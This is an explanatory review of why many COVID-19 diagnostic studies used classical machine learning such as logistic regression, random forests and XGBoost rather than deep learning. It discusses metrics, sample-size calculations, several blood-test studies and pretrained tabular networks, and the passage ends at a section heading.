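# Why many COVID-19 diagnostic studies chose classical machine learning over deep learning

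## The diagnostic problem, the two families of methods, and which studies used which

Doctors first recognised COVID-19, the respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Within weeks, researchers were publishing models that estimated whether a patient was infected without testing for the virus. The models used blood counts, temperature and pulse, reported symptoms, chest X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans and, in a few cases, the sound of a cough. In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) counted 47 diagnostic models by 7 April 2020. After two years of updates, their final count was 125.

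The models fall into two families, and both learn from patients whose infection status a laboratory has confirmed. An algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match that status as closely as possible. Classical machine learning uses a table of chosen measurements, called features, such as lymphocyte count, with one row per patient and one column per feature. Deep learning trains neural networks with several layers, which can learn features directly from raw images or sound. The choice between them depended heavily on the kind of data a team had.

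### Why hospitals wanted a model

The reference test for infection was RT-PCR (reverse transcription polymerase chain reaction). A laboratory takes a swab, converts any viral RNA on it into DNA, and copies that DNA until there is enough to detect. In 2020 the result often took more than 24 hours because laboratories had more samples than they could handle (Locquet, Diep and colleagues, 2021, *A systematic review of prediction models to diagnose COVID-19 in adults*). Kits, reagents and trained staff also ran short, especially in poorer countries.

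The test also missed some infected people. *A Survey of COVID-19 Diagnosis Using Routine Blood Tests* (Abbasi Habashi, Koyuncu and Alizadehsani, 2023) puts its sensitivity, the share of infected people it flags, at 60 to 71%, which would mean it missed 29 to 40% of them. *Exploring Machine Learning Strategies in COVID-19 Prognostic Modelling* (Najjar, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) gives a false-negative rate of up to 20%. Both figures come from earlier work and they disagree, so the true rate is less certain than either suggests.

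A day's wait mattered because the hospital had to put the patient somewhere in the meantime. Locquet and colleagues cite an estimate that 12.5% of the COVID-19 cases in British and Italian hospitals during the first wave were caught there. Yet within an hour or two of arrival, staff usually had other information, including vital signs and blood tests. The infection changes blood markers such as C-reactive protein and lactate dehydrogenase, which doctors read as signs of inflammation and tissue damage. Many patients also had a chest X-ray, which is cheap and available almost everywhere but misses more cases than CT. CT uses more radiation, is less widely available and risks spreading infection in the scanner room. A model that combined such data could sort patients while the swab was still waiting to be tested.

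All 13 diagnostic models in the review by Locquet and colleagues were trained to predict RT-PCR results, so an infected patient with a false-negative swab was labelled uninfected in the training data. Such a model can be faster than RT-PCR, but agreement with RT-PCR cannot show that it is more accurate. The need for these models was also short-lived, because testing became widely available after the summer of 2020. Wynants and colleagues eventually stopped following diagnostic models for that reason.

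### How each method turns measurements into a prediction

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products to a starting constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Locquet and colleagues reprint one such model from a Spanish hospital, built on 777 people with suspected infection. The sum starts at −1.76. Marked loss of taste adds 1.83, marked loss of smell 0.88, breathlessness 0.79, diarrhoea 0.70 and fever 0.61, while being female subtracts 1.13. A man with fever and marked loss of taste scores −1.76 + 1.83 + 0.61 = 0.68. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns 0.68 into a probability of 66%. A woman with the same symptoms scores −0.45, or 39%, and a man with none of the listed symptoms has a probability of 15%. Anyone can redo this sum by hand, which is most of what people mean when they call logistic regression readable. The weights can also be read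 as changes in the odds. Since e^1.83 is about 6.2, marked loss of taste multiplies the odds of infection by about 6.2 if everything else stays the same. If two features matter only in combination, the developer has to add that combination as a feature, because the method does not detect such combinations automatically.

A decision tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the lymphocyte count is below 1.3 and, if so, whether the patient has a fever. The training algorithm tries the possible cut-offs on every feature, keeps the one that best separates infected from uninfected patients, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. A new patient follows the branches to an end point, and the prediction is the share of training patients at that end point who had the infection. A tree with three or four questions is short enough to print on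 a card. A tree that keeps splitting until each end point holds only a handful of patients will fit its training data very closely but predict poorly for new patients.

Random forests reduce this problem by growing hundreds of trees and taking the majority vote or average of their predictions. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the patients and usually considers a random subset of features at each split. The trees therefore make different errors, which partly cancel. Gomes, Kamrowski and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Used to Combat COVID-19* that accuracy depends on how good the individual trees are and how much they differ from one another, and that adding more trees does not in itself make the forest fit noise. Although random forests are a classical method, their predictions are hard to follow because they combine so many trees.

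Gradient boosting also combines trees, but it adds them in sequence. A small first tree makes a rough prediction, and the next tree learns to predict the remaining errors. The algorithm scales down that tree's output, adds it to the running total, and repeats the process for perhaps several hundred rounds. XGBoost is the most common implementation in COVID-19 papers. It can handle missing values, which is useful for hospital records because hardly any patients have had every test.

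A support vector machine treats each patient as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. It looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between the infected and uninfected points. The patients closest to the boundary, called the support vectors, fix its position. If no flat boundary separates the two groups well, the algorithm can calculate as if the points lay in a space with more dimensions, where a suitable flat boundary may exist. That boundary is curved in the original space. The prediction for a new patient depends on which side of the boundary the patient falls. The raw output is a distance from the boundary, so getting a probability requires a further conversion step.

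Convolutional neural networks, the usual kind of deep learning for images, take an image's pixels as input. A kernel (a small grid of weights, often three by three) slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results, producing a new grid with high values wherever the kernel's pattern occurs. Kernels in the next layer slide over that grid in turn. Early layers detect lines and curves, later layers detect larger and more specific structures, and the last layers convert all this into a probability for each diagnosis. During training, the algorithm compares the output with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, over many passes through the data. The number of weights sets these networks apart. VGG16, a network common in chest X-ray studies, has about 16.8 million weights between two neighbouring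 layers of 4,096 units alone, while the Spanish symptom model has seven numbers in total.

### Overfitting, and how image researchers got round it

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data that do not hold for new patients. Wynants and colleagues list an early model from a Chinese fever clinic that used 18 features and was built on 132 patients, 26 of whom had suspected COVID-19 pneumonia. With so few cases, some blood value is bound to differ between the two groups by chance, and the algorithm cannot distinguish that difference from an effect of the disease. Under the checklist the reviewers applied, a dataset is large if it has at least ten cases for every feature the developers considered, and the fever clinic had fewer than two.

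It was not an outlier. Across the 232 models in their third update, which covers predictions of severe illness and death as well as diagnosis, Wynants and colleagues report a median of 338 patients for development, 69 of whom had the outcome. At ten cases per feature, 69 cases are enough for six or seven features. They add that small samples raise the risk of overfitting most when the modelling is complex, which is the main statistical argument for simple methods. Classical methods can still overfit, however. A support vector machine will do so if its boundary is flexible enough and there are few enough patients, so Abbasi Habashi and colleagues are too generous in calling overfitting very unlikely with this method.

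Researchers who worked with images could partly make up for a shortage of labelled data through transfer learning. This means taking a network already trained on one task and continuing its training on another. They usually started with a network trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled everyday photographs. Edges and textures look much the same in photographs and X-rays, so what the network's early layers have learned remains useful. According to Mano, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Applied to COVID-19*, teams relied on transfer learning to cut both training time and the number of labelled images they needed. Many also enlarged their datasets by flipping, rotating and cropping the images they had. Pretraining on photographs was not comparably useful for tables of blood results, because their columns have no counterpart in images.

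### How to judge a prediction

Suppose a model scores ten patients. The four infected patients get 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and the six uninfected patients get 0.75, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the hospital treats any score above 0.5 as positive, the model correctly identifies three of the four infected patients, a sensitivity of 75%, and four of the six uninfected patients, a specificity of 67%. If the hospital lowers the cut-off to 0.25, the model identifies all four infected patients but only three of the uninfected ones. Neither figure is very informative alone, because changing the cut-off can raise one while lowering the other.

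The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the proportion of pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient in which the infected patient has the higher score. Here that is 20 of 24 pairs, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Wynants and colleagues report the same quantity as the C index. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, halving every predicted risk would leave it at 0.83. Calibration measures how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about one in five has the infection.

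A doctor reading a negative result needs the negative predictive value, the share of people with negative results who are uninfected. With the cut-off at 0.5, the model classifies five of the ten patients as negative and four of those are uninfected, so the value is 80%. If the same four infected patients were among 60 uninfected ones whose scores followed the same pattern, the model would classify 40 of the 60 as negative, plus the one infected patient it missed before. The negative predictive value would rise to 40 out of 41, or 98%, because infection is rarer, even though the model is no better.

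Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, has a similar weakness. *Harnessing Machine Learning in Early COVID-19 Detection and Prognosis* (Dabbagh, Jamal and colleagues, 2023) found that it was the most common measure in 66 early studies. A public dataset from the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in Brazil appears throughout the blood-test literature, and Abbasi Habashi and colleagues list it in several entries as having 5,644 patients, 559 of them positive. A model that classified all of those patients as uninfected would be 90% accurate.

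All these numbers also depend on which patients are used to calculate them. Scores on the training patients overstate the model's performance. Internal validation keeps back some patients from the same source for testing, or rotates the part kept back so that every patient is used for testing (cross-validation). This can reveal that a model has memorised individual patients, but not that it relies on features of a particular hospital, such as its scanner, laboratory equipment or mix of patients, because the test patients share them. External validation tests the finished model on patients from a source that supplied no training data. Wynants and colleagues rank it above internal validation, but only 46 of the 232 models they reviewed were externally validated in the study that introduced them, and they rated nearly all 232 at high risk of bias.

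### The reasons, and the counts

Three reasons for choosing classical methods come up often. Deep networks need more data than most hospitals could collect in 2020. Classical models are easier for clinicians to interpret. Classical models train and run on ordinary computers.

Abbasi Habashi and colleagues describe a version of each of the three as an obstacle to deep learning on blood tests. But they say the shortage of data affects classical models too, and that free services such as Google Colab already give researchers access to powerful processors. Their 2023 review explains choices that other people had made earlier, so it is weaker evidence of motive than a model builder's own statement. It also doesn't establish whether the reasons were good.

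For routine blood tests, the preference for classical methods is clear. Of the 92 studies in the same survey, 82 used them. Random forests were the most common at 16% of the methods used, followed by logistic regression at 14%, and support vector machines and XGBoost at 11% each. Several of the studies listed as classical also tried neural networks, and the list of deep learning studies (11 entries, although 92 minus 82 is 10) includes one "deep forest", which is built from decision trees. Reclassifying these studies would not change the overall preference much.

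Most studies of chest images used deep learning instead. Of 320 papers between 1 January and 3 October 2020 that proposed models for COVID-19 from X-rays or CT scans, 254 described deep learning and 69 classical methods, with three papers in both groups. Sixty-two of the papers were documented well enough for a closer look, though none of their models was ready for clinical use. Among these, 22 papers diagnosed the disease from X-rays, and only three of those used hand-designed features, which are measurements a person specified in advance. For diagnosis from CT, 18 papers used deep learning and eight used classical methods, and five of those eight used logistic regression as the final step.

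This matters for the whole field because so many of the studies used images. Of the 125 diagnostic models in the final count by Wynants and colleagues, 75 used medical images. The reviewers grouped the models by data type, which does not show how many of the 75 were deep networks, but they describe the group as a mixture of standard and purpose-built deep learning architectures. Dabbagh and colleagues found that, of 66 studies from the first half of 2020, 79% relied on chest imaging and 70% on deep learning (74% in another passage of the same review). They suggest that open image collections and ready-made networks made this approach popular. That is plausible, because a group with no hospital partner could download both and have a paper within weeks, while patients' blood results were mostly in hospital records.

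The review by Mano and colleagues covers 64 papers up to October 2020. Fifty-two used only images, and nearly all of those relied on convolutional networks. Ten used only clinical or laboratory data. Of those ten, five used logistic regression, two used neural networks, and one each used a support vector machine, a random forest and XGBoost.

Najjar and colleagues reviewed 204 studies and recorded only the best-performing model in each. They sorted the studies by purpose into diagnosis, severity (how ill a patient is or is likely to become) and outcome (such as death or admission to intensive care). The table gives the number of studies in which each of the three most common methods performed best.

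| Purpose | Studies | Convolutional network | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 38 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Severity | 65 | 17 | 12 | 8 |
| Outcome | 102 | 14 | 25 | 23 |

(The rows add to 205 because the review gives the number of diagnostic studies as 38 in one place and 37 in another.) Convolutional networks were the leading method in more than half of the diagnostic studies and about one in seven of the outcome studies. Across all 204 studies, classical methods led by roughly two to one. That overall ratio needs care because the search terms included "prognos*", which favours outcome studies over diagnostic ones, and because the count leaves out methods that a team tried and found second-best.

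Gomes and colleagues describe the same divide in 108 papers, most of them from 2021 and 2022, with deep learning used for diagnosis and simpler methods for prognosis. They concentrated on CT, and chest scans and X-rays were also the most common inputs for diagnosis in the review by Najjar and colleagues, so neither review shows whether a study's purpose or its type of data determined the method.

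The 13 models that Locquet and colleagues collected help separate the effect of a model's purpose from that of its input, because all 13 are for diagnosis and none takes raw images. Most are logistic regressions or point scores, three of the teams used XGBoost, and the review names no deep network. Any chest X-ray findings enter as a column in the table, such as a yes or no for visible infiltrates in the lungs. So researchers turned to deep learning because they had images to analyse, not because the task was diagnosis. Purpose may also have had some effect. Among the better-documented imaging papers, the 19 that predicted a patient's course mostly used regression models and random forests, and 12 of them took hand-designed measurements from the scans.

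A shortage of data does not fully explain the choice of classical methods for tabular data either. The largest of the 13 models also used gradient boosting, although its developers trained it on 12,183 patients and tested it on 172,754 more.

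## Blood-test classifiers trained on a few hundred patients

Few teams had close to 12,183 patients in the spring of 2020. The earliest blood-test models came from hospitals that had confirmed a couple of hundred infections at most. Three of these models, from China, Italy and Slovenia, used different classical methods. The Chinese and Italian teams gave the small number of patients as a reason, while the Slovenian team tried a deep network and dropped it.

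### Wuhan and Kunshan: a support vector machine

*Triaging moderate COVID-19 and other viral pneumonias from routine blood tests* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2020) aimed to distinguish moderate COVID-19 from other viral pneumonias of similar severity. Wuhan Union Hospital admitted the 208 COVID-19 patients between 18 January and 22 February 2020. Kunshan People's Hospital, near Shanghai, tested the blood of the 86 comparison patients between January 2016 and December 2019.

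Individual doctors had decided which tests to order, so almost every test was missing for at least one patient. The team dropped any test that half of a group lacked, then any patient who lacked more than 20% of the remaining tests, and filled the remaining gaps with each test's average value. That left 13 blood values, including white cell counts, C-reactive protein and lactate dehydrogenase. Adding age and sex made 15 features.

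To score each method, the team trained it on 293 patients, predicted the one left out, and repeated this until every patient had been left out once. The results with age and sex included were:

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 87.5% | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| Random forest | 93.8% | 72.1% | 82.9% |
| Decision tree | 89.4% | 74.4% | 81.9% |
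| Support vector machine, flat boundary | 75.0% | 82.6% | 78.8% |

The 84% "accuracy" in the paper's abstract is balanced accuracy, the average in the last column. It is the fairer measure here because labelling all 294 patients as infected would give an ordinary accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

Bao and colleagues attributed the forest's lower specificity to the shape of its boundary. A tree splits on one blood value at a time, so it can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase, whereas a support vector machine can draw the slant directly. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. When the team excluded age and sex, the forest scored slightly higher (85.7% against 85.2%), and with 86 comparison patients, a single patient changes specificity by more than a percentage point. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the team tried many settings for each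 method and reported the best result, using the same left-out patients to choose the setting and to score it.

They wrote that the problem was "not suitable for deep learning at this point" because they had too few samples, and they expected deep learning to be worth trying once much more data became available. They described random forests and support vector machines as suitable for small samples, but they did not train a neural network for comparison, so the study does not show whether avoiding deep learning was the right choice.

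A bigger problem is that infection status in this dataset coincides exactly with hospital, city and year. Any difference between the two laboratories in equipment, reagents or the patients they usually served is a confounder, because it separates the groups just as an effect of the virus would. The paper presents the gap in time as an advantage, since nobody with undetected COVID-19 could be among the comparison patients. That is true, but the gap also makes it impossible to tell how much of the 84% comes from the disease. Leaving out one patient at a time is internal validation, so it cannot reveal the problem. A different algorithm, or a thousand more patients from the same two hospitals, would not have removed it.

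### Milan: a random forest

*Detection of COVID-19 Infection from Routine Blood Exams with Machine Learning* (Brinati, Campagner and colleagues, 2020) had a better comparison group. The study used 279 patients chosen at random from those admitted to San Raffaele Hospital with COVID-19 symptoms between the end of February and the middle of March 2020. Of these, 177 had positive swabs and 102 had negative ones. Both groups came to the same hospital in the same weeks, and they are the kind of patients for whom a doctor would want a prediction.

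The features were age, sex and 12 blood values, again with many values missing. Half the patients had no result for one liver enzyme, gamma-glutamyl transferase, and 30% had none for lactate dehydrogenase. The team estimated each missing value from the patient's other values, fitting the estimation method on the training patients only so that no information about the test patients leaked into the model. They then compared seven classical methods with nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses a method's settings and an outer loop scores it on patients not used to choose them. This avoids the step that inflated the Wuhan study's results.

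The team held out 20% of the 279 patients as a test set. A random forest with 13 features (they dropped sex, which added almost nothing) reached 82% accuracy, 92% sensitivity, 65% specificity and an AUROC of 0.84. Logistic regression reached 78%, 93%, 50% and 0.85 on the same measures. They chose the forest for its specificity, but the test set had only about 56 people, about 20 of them uninfected, so the gap between 65% and 50% is a difference of roughly three patients. In cross-validation, the interval for balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.80 for the forest and 0.64 to 0.74 for logistic regression. The forest was probably a little better, but the study was too small to show it.

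In the same paper, the team built a second forest that gives no prediction when its confidence is low. It classified 70% of the test patients, with 86% accuracy, 95% sensitivity and 75% specificity, and left the remaining 30% for a swab or an X-ray.

Brinati and colleagues named the low number of cases as their most obvious limitation. They said they had addressed it with nested cross-validation and models "known to be effective also with moderately sized samples". They did not compare any neural networks. The group later gathered 1,624 blood samples from the same hospital, and *Deep forest model for diagnosing COVID-19 from routine blood tests* reports accuracies of 74 to 88% and AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.90 for five classical methods on these samples. Nearly six times as many samples raised the best accuracy from 82% to 88%, which suggests that the shortage of patients only partly limited the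 first model. Routine blood values may not carry enough information to do much better. The group also tested its blood-count models on data from other hospitals in *External validation of Machine Learning models for COVID-19 detection*.

### Ljubljana: gradient boosting

Kukar, Gunčar and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 diagnosis by routine blood tests using machine learning*, used the most imbalanced data of the three studies. Their dataset combined 160 consecutive patients with symptomatic COVID-19, admitted to the University Medical Centre Ljubljana in March and April 2020, with 5,333 patients admitted to the same department between 2012 and 2019 with 225 different bacterial and viral diagnoses. They chose the size of the second group so that about 3% of the dataset had COVID-19, matching the share of positive results among people tested at the time. From 117 measurements, they kept the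 35 blood values available for at least a quarter of the COVID-19 patients, and added age and sex.

This team did try deep learning, comparing a random forest, a deep neural network and XGBoost in initial runs. They kept XGBoost because it performed significantly better and needed less computing power. They also valued its ability to handle missing values. This comparison is better evidence than Bao's remark about sample size, but the paper gives no scores for the other two methods, so a reader cannot tell how far behind the network was or how much effort went into tuning it.

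In ten-fold cross-validation, the XGBoost model had an AUROC of 0.97. The team then set a decision threshold, a step they call calibration although it does not adjust the predicted risks. At that threshold, the model identified 131 of the 160 infected patients (82%) and wrongly flagged 112 of the 5,333 others, a specificity of 98%. Because uninfected patients far outnumbered infected ones, 46% of the people it flagged did not have COVID-19. Its overall accuracy was 97.4%, compared with 97.1% for labelling everyone as uninfected.

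The AUROC of 0.97 in Ljubljana is far above the 0.84 in Milan. Kukar and colleagues discuss a Brazilian study of 235 patients that reached 0.85, and they think it did worse mainly because it had only 13 blood values. The choice of uninfected patients may also explain the gap. In the Brazilian and Milan studies, these patients had taken swab tests during the pandemic. In Ljubljana they dated from up to eight years earlier, so any change in the laboratory's analysers, or in which tests doctors ordered, would also help a model tell the groups apart. XGBoost is well suited to picking up such changes. When a value is missing, each tree sends the patient down whichever branch reduced the error most in training, so the fact that a doctor did not order a test can count as evidence. The most important feature in the Ljubljana model was the concentration of haemoglobin in red blood cells, which an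 analyser calculates from other measurements and which a new machine could shift. This doesn't prove that the model relied on such differences, but the study's design cannot rule it out.

Several authors were affiliated with Smart Blood Analytics, the company that offered the model online. They acknowledged that 160 positive patients was a limited number and estimated that at least 1,000 would improve the results.

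### Why a shortage of patients favours simple models

These choices reflect how much a model must learn relative to the available data. Logistic regression on 13 features estimates 14 numbers, one weight per feature and a constant. Even a small neural network on the same features, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, estimates 1,537. With 279 patients, the network has more than five parameters per patient, so it can easily overfit.

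Using hand-chosen blood values further reduces what a model has to learn. C-reactive protein, for example, is a single laboratory measurement with a known link to inflammation. The model only has to learn whether a higher value makes COVID-19 more or less likely, by how much, and how to combine it with a dozen other values. A network that starts from a raw image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, none of which means anything alone, so it must work out what to measure before it can learn what the measurements imply.

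In *A Clinical Decision Web to Predict ICU Admission or Death* (2021), a study of prognosis, Aznar-Gimeno, Esteban and colleagues wrote that deep learning does better when there is a great deal of data or when nobody knows which features matter, and that classical methods are preferable when the dataset is not too large. On records from hospitals in Aragon, Spain, covering 3,623 patients and up to 165 variables, they found that XGBoost predicted intensive care admission or death better than a random forest and a simple neural network. They then cut the features to 20, mainly so that a doctor could enter them by hand. The Aragon dataset had 13 times as many patients as the Milan one, so a lack of data was not the only reason a classical method did better.

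Discarding features is a common remedy for small datasets. Velichko, Huyut and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Sensors for Diagnosis of COVID-19 Disease Using Routine Blood Values*, recommend it because the number of samples an algorithm needs grows with the number of features. From 51 blood values in 5,296 patients at one Turkish hospital, they selected 11 and reported 100% accuracy with a form of gradient boosting. That accuracy is suspicious because the labels came from RT-PCR, which misses some infected people, so a model that really detected the disease would sometimes disagree with the labels. One possible cause is that the team replaced missing values with the average, so a repeated value would identify patients who never had a particular blood test. Selecting features reduces what a model has to learn, but it does not stop the model from relying on patterns like this instead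 of signs of disease.

Bao and colleagues were right to treat the lack of data as temporary. By 2022, Zuin, Araujo and colleagues had 809,254 blood counts from Brazil for *Prediction of SARS-CoV-2-positivity from million-scale complete blood counts*, though the need for such models had largely passed by then.

### How many patients logistic regression needs

The usual rule of ten cases per feature gives a quick check on the three studies. Counting the smaller of the two groups, Bao and colleagues had 5.7 patients per feature, the Milan team 7.8 and the Ljubljana team 4.3. All three fall short. But the rule is crude, and in 2019 Riley, Snell and colleagues, in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, replaced it with a calculation. For logistic regression the minimum number of patients is

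n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

where ln is the natural logarithm and the other symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of patients needed to develop the model, infected and uninfected together.
- P is the number of predictor parameters, meaning every weight the developers consider, including those for features they later drop. A feature whose effect follows a curve needs more than one.
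- S is the shrinkage factor, a measure of overfitting. Weights fitted to a small dataset come out too large, and S is the number that corrects them when the developer multiplies every weight by it. A value of 1 means no overfitting, and Riley and colleagues recommend aiming for at least 0.9.
- R² is the Cox–Snell R², which measures how much better the model fits the outcomes than a model that gives every patient the same risk. The formula needs the value expected in new patients.

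In one of their examples, developers used data from 394 patients, 84 of whom died, to build a model of one-year mortality in people with diabetes who were starting dialysis. The model's shrinkage factor S was 0.903, so the developers multiplied every weight by 0.903, which reduced the weight for smoking from 0.631 to 0.570.

The likelihood ratio statistic (LR) measures how much the predictors improve the fit to the training data. Even a useless predictor raises the LR by about 1 on average, so P useless predictors would produce an LR of about P. The fraction P/LR is therefore roughly the share of the improvement due to chance, and S is the remainder, 1 − P/LR. The LR grows in proportion to the number of patients, at a rate that depends on R². Solving for the number of patients that makes S equal to 0.9 gives the formula.

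For the Milan study, P = 13 and S = 0.9. If R² is 0.2, logistic regression needs 13 / (−0.1 × ln(1 − 0.2/0.9)), or about 517 patients. If R² is 0.35, it needs about 264. The study had 279, which is enough if blood tests predict infection well (R² = 0.35) but little more than half the number needed if they predict it moderately (R² = 0.2).

Both values of R² are assumptions. Riley and colleagues advise taking R² from earlier models for similar patients, but in March 2020 there were none for this task. They observe that R² is often below 0.3 in models of this kind, partly because its maximum falls when the outcome is rare, from 0.75 if half the patients have the disease to 0.33 if 5% do. With 63% infected, as in Milan, the maximum is about 0.73, so 0.35 is optimistic but not unreasonable.

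Even on the favourable answer, the Milan dataset is only just large enough. The Milan team also considered sex as a feature, which raises P to 14 and the two results to about 557 and 284. Riley and colleagues set two further conditions, and a study must meet all three. One limits the gap between the fit in the training data and the fit expected in new patients. The other requires enough patients to estimate the overall share who are infected to within five percentage points, which at 63% takes 357. The Milan dataset was too small to meet that condition, whatever the value of R². The Milan paper reports no calculation of this sort, which was normal. The systematic review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* applied the same three conditions to published models across medicine and found that developers were ignoring them.

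The calculation also shows why requiring a fixed number of cases per feature is misleading. In examples from Riley and colleagues, a model for diagnosing Chagas disease needs only 4.8 cases per parameter because earlier work suggests that its predictors are strong, while a model for predicting whether blood clots will return needs 23 because its predictors are weak.

### Classical methods that need more data than logistic regression

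The formula applies to logistic regression, which none of the three teams chose as its main model. The methods they chose are likely to need more patients. The best-known evidence is a simulation study by van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, which compared logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks.

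They took real records of 1,282 patients with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with serious brain injuries and 3,181 with minor head injuries, and copied each set several times to make large artificial populations. They then fitted each method to a whole population and used the fitted model to generate new outcomes, so that each method supplied the true pattern in turn and none was always favoured. Finally, they trained all five methods on samples of increasing size, repeated each size 100 times, and measured the AUROC on both the training sample and the half of the population they had kept back.

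Logistic regression reached a stable AUROC at about 20 to 50 events per variable, where an event is a patient with the outcome. Support vector machines, neural networks and random forests were still unstable above 200, and the gap between their training and validation scores stayed large. In one setting, a random forest needed 850 events per variable to bring that gap below 0.01. Single trees needed less data than these three methods but predicted poorly at every sample size. The researchers concluded that the flexible methods may need more than ten times as many events per variable as logistic regression.

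The gap between training and validation scores is a harsh test for a random forest, because its trees can fit their training patients almost perfectly and so give a high training AUROC however well the forest does on new patients. Van der Ploeg and colleagues found that forests did about as well as logistic regression on held-out patients, and concluded that nobody should trust a forest's training score. They also ran the methods largely on default settings and did not include gradient boosting. So their results do not show that the Milan forest was a bad choice, and its AUROC of 0.84, against 0.85 for logistic regression, fits their finding well.

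The simulation results undermine the reason developers gave for choosing classical methods. Bao and colleagues called support vector machines robust with small samples, but in this simulation the method was still unstable with 35 times as many patients per variable as they had. Classical methods can also overfit badly on a few hundred patients. If developers had chosen mainly on the basis of limited data, they would have had reason to use logistic regression with a handful of features, which the formula also supports.

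### Pretrained networks for small tables

The case against deep learning on small tables has weakened since the pandemic, because researchers found a way to pretrain a network for them. Photographs are unsuitable for this pretraining, so they train TabPFN (tabular prior-data fitted network) on millions of artificial tables that a program generates from random cause-and-effect rules. In each table, the network predicts hidden labels from the labeled rows, and over many tables it learns a general procedure for making predictions from tabular data.

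To use the network, a hospital would enter its labelled patients together with the new one. In the current version, the network converts each patient's row into a list of numbers, then gives each labelled patient a weight based on how similar their list is to the new patient's. The weights add up to 1, and the predicted probability of infection is the total weight on infected patients. If those patients hold 0.7 of the weight, the prediction is 70%. The network has millions of parameters, but they stay fixed, so the parameter-counting argument does not apply: the 279 patients do not have to determine them.

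Hollmann and colleagues published the second version of TabPFN in *Nature* in 2025. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, put its reported lead over the strongest rival methods at 0.13 to 0.19 in normalised AUROC. Normalised AUROC is rescaled for each dataset, so the gain in AUROC itself was smaller. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), from the developer Prior Labs, the first version suited tables of up to 1,000 rows and 100 features, the second 10,000 rows and 500 features, and the third, from May 2026, a million rows with 200 features. The company reports that the third version, without any tuning, beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours. Prior Labs also sells an enhanced version, so independent tests matter more, particularly on clinical data.

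Shaktah and colleagues ran one of the more careful comparisons, testing TabPFN 2.5 against 12 established methods on 12 clinical tasks, such as predicting cancer survival or hereditary hearing loss. TabPFN beat the best established method on two tasks and lost on ten, but most of the differences were within 0.02 AUROC. Its median running time was 5.5 times as long. The comparison somewhat favours the established methods, since TabPFN faced whichever of the 12 happened to score best on each task. The datasets ranged from 788 to 139,528 patients, so the results provide little evidence about tables the size of Milan's. Of the 21 earlier clinical comparisons the researchers counted, TabPFN did better in seven, other methods did better in seven, and the result depended on the task in the other seven.

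Size seems to explain part of the disagreement. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes these average scores for XGBoost and the third version of TabPFN on medical data, where higher is better:

| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill hospital patients) | 0.981 | 0.979 |
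| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.759 |

TabPFN leads on the three small public tables, although its leads for diabetes and heart disease are smaller than the variation between runs. XGBoost leads clearly on the two large collections of hospital records. Lending data show a similar trend. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, another gradient boosting method, on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting loan defaults. TabPFN-3's relative gain shrank as the datasets grew, and it lost only on a dataset of 307,511 loans.

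The closest parallel to the COVID-19 studies is *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, which used routine laboratory results to detect a form of asthma. TabPFN had an AUROC of 0.964 against XGBoost's 0.890 on patients from the original source, and 0.925 against 0.846 on later patients. XGBoost, a classical method, had clearly overfit, with an AUROC of 0.999 on its training data. At an outside hospital, however, XGBoost scored 0.912 and TabPFN 0.858. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so XGBoost may not really be better there, but testing only on patients from the original source would not have shown that TabPFN's large lead disappeared at another hospital.

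Smaller studies tend to favour TabPFN, but not conclusively. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* reports that it averaged 0.822, against 0.787 for a random forest and 0.728 for logistic regression, but warns that the small sample limits any conclusion about which method is better. *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model* used admission data to predict kidney injury. It found that TabPFN ranked patients best and that its predicted risks agreed well with actual outcomes, while several boosting models were overconfident.

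Developers now cite small datasets both as a reason to avoid deep learning and as a reason to use pretrained networks. *Development and external validation of a machine learning model*, a July 2026 study of 228 patients with bleeding around the brain, excludes deep learning because so few patients are "insufficient for reliable training of high-parameter models". Bao and colleagues made the same argument in 2020, and it still holds for networks trained from scratch. *Development and validation of an AI approach for hyperbilirubinemia assessment*, which predicts raised bilirubin from routine blood counts in about 1,000 patients, gives the risk of overfitting as its reason for including TabPFN, a pretrained network.

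## Models a clinician can read: a symptom questionnaire in Israel and a decision tree in Wuhan

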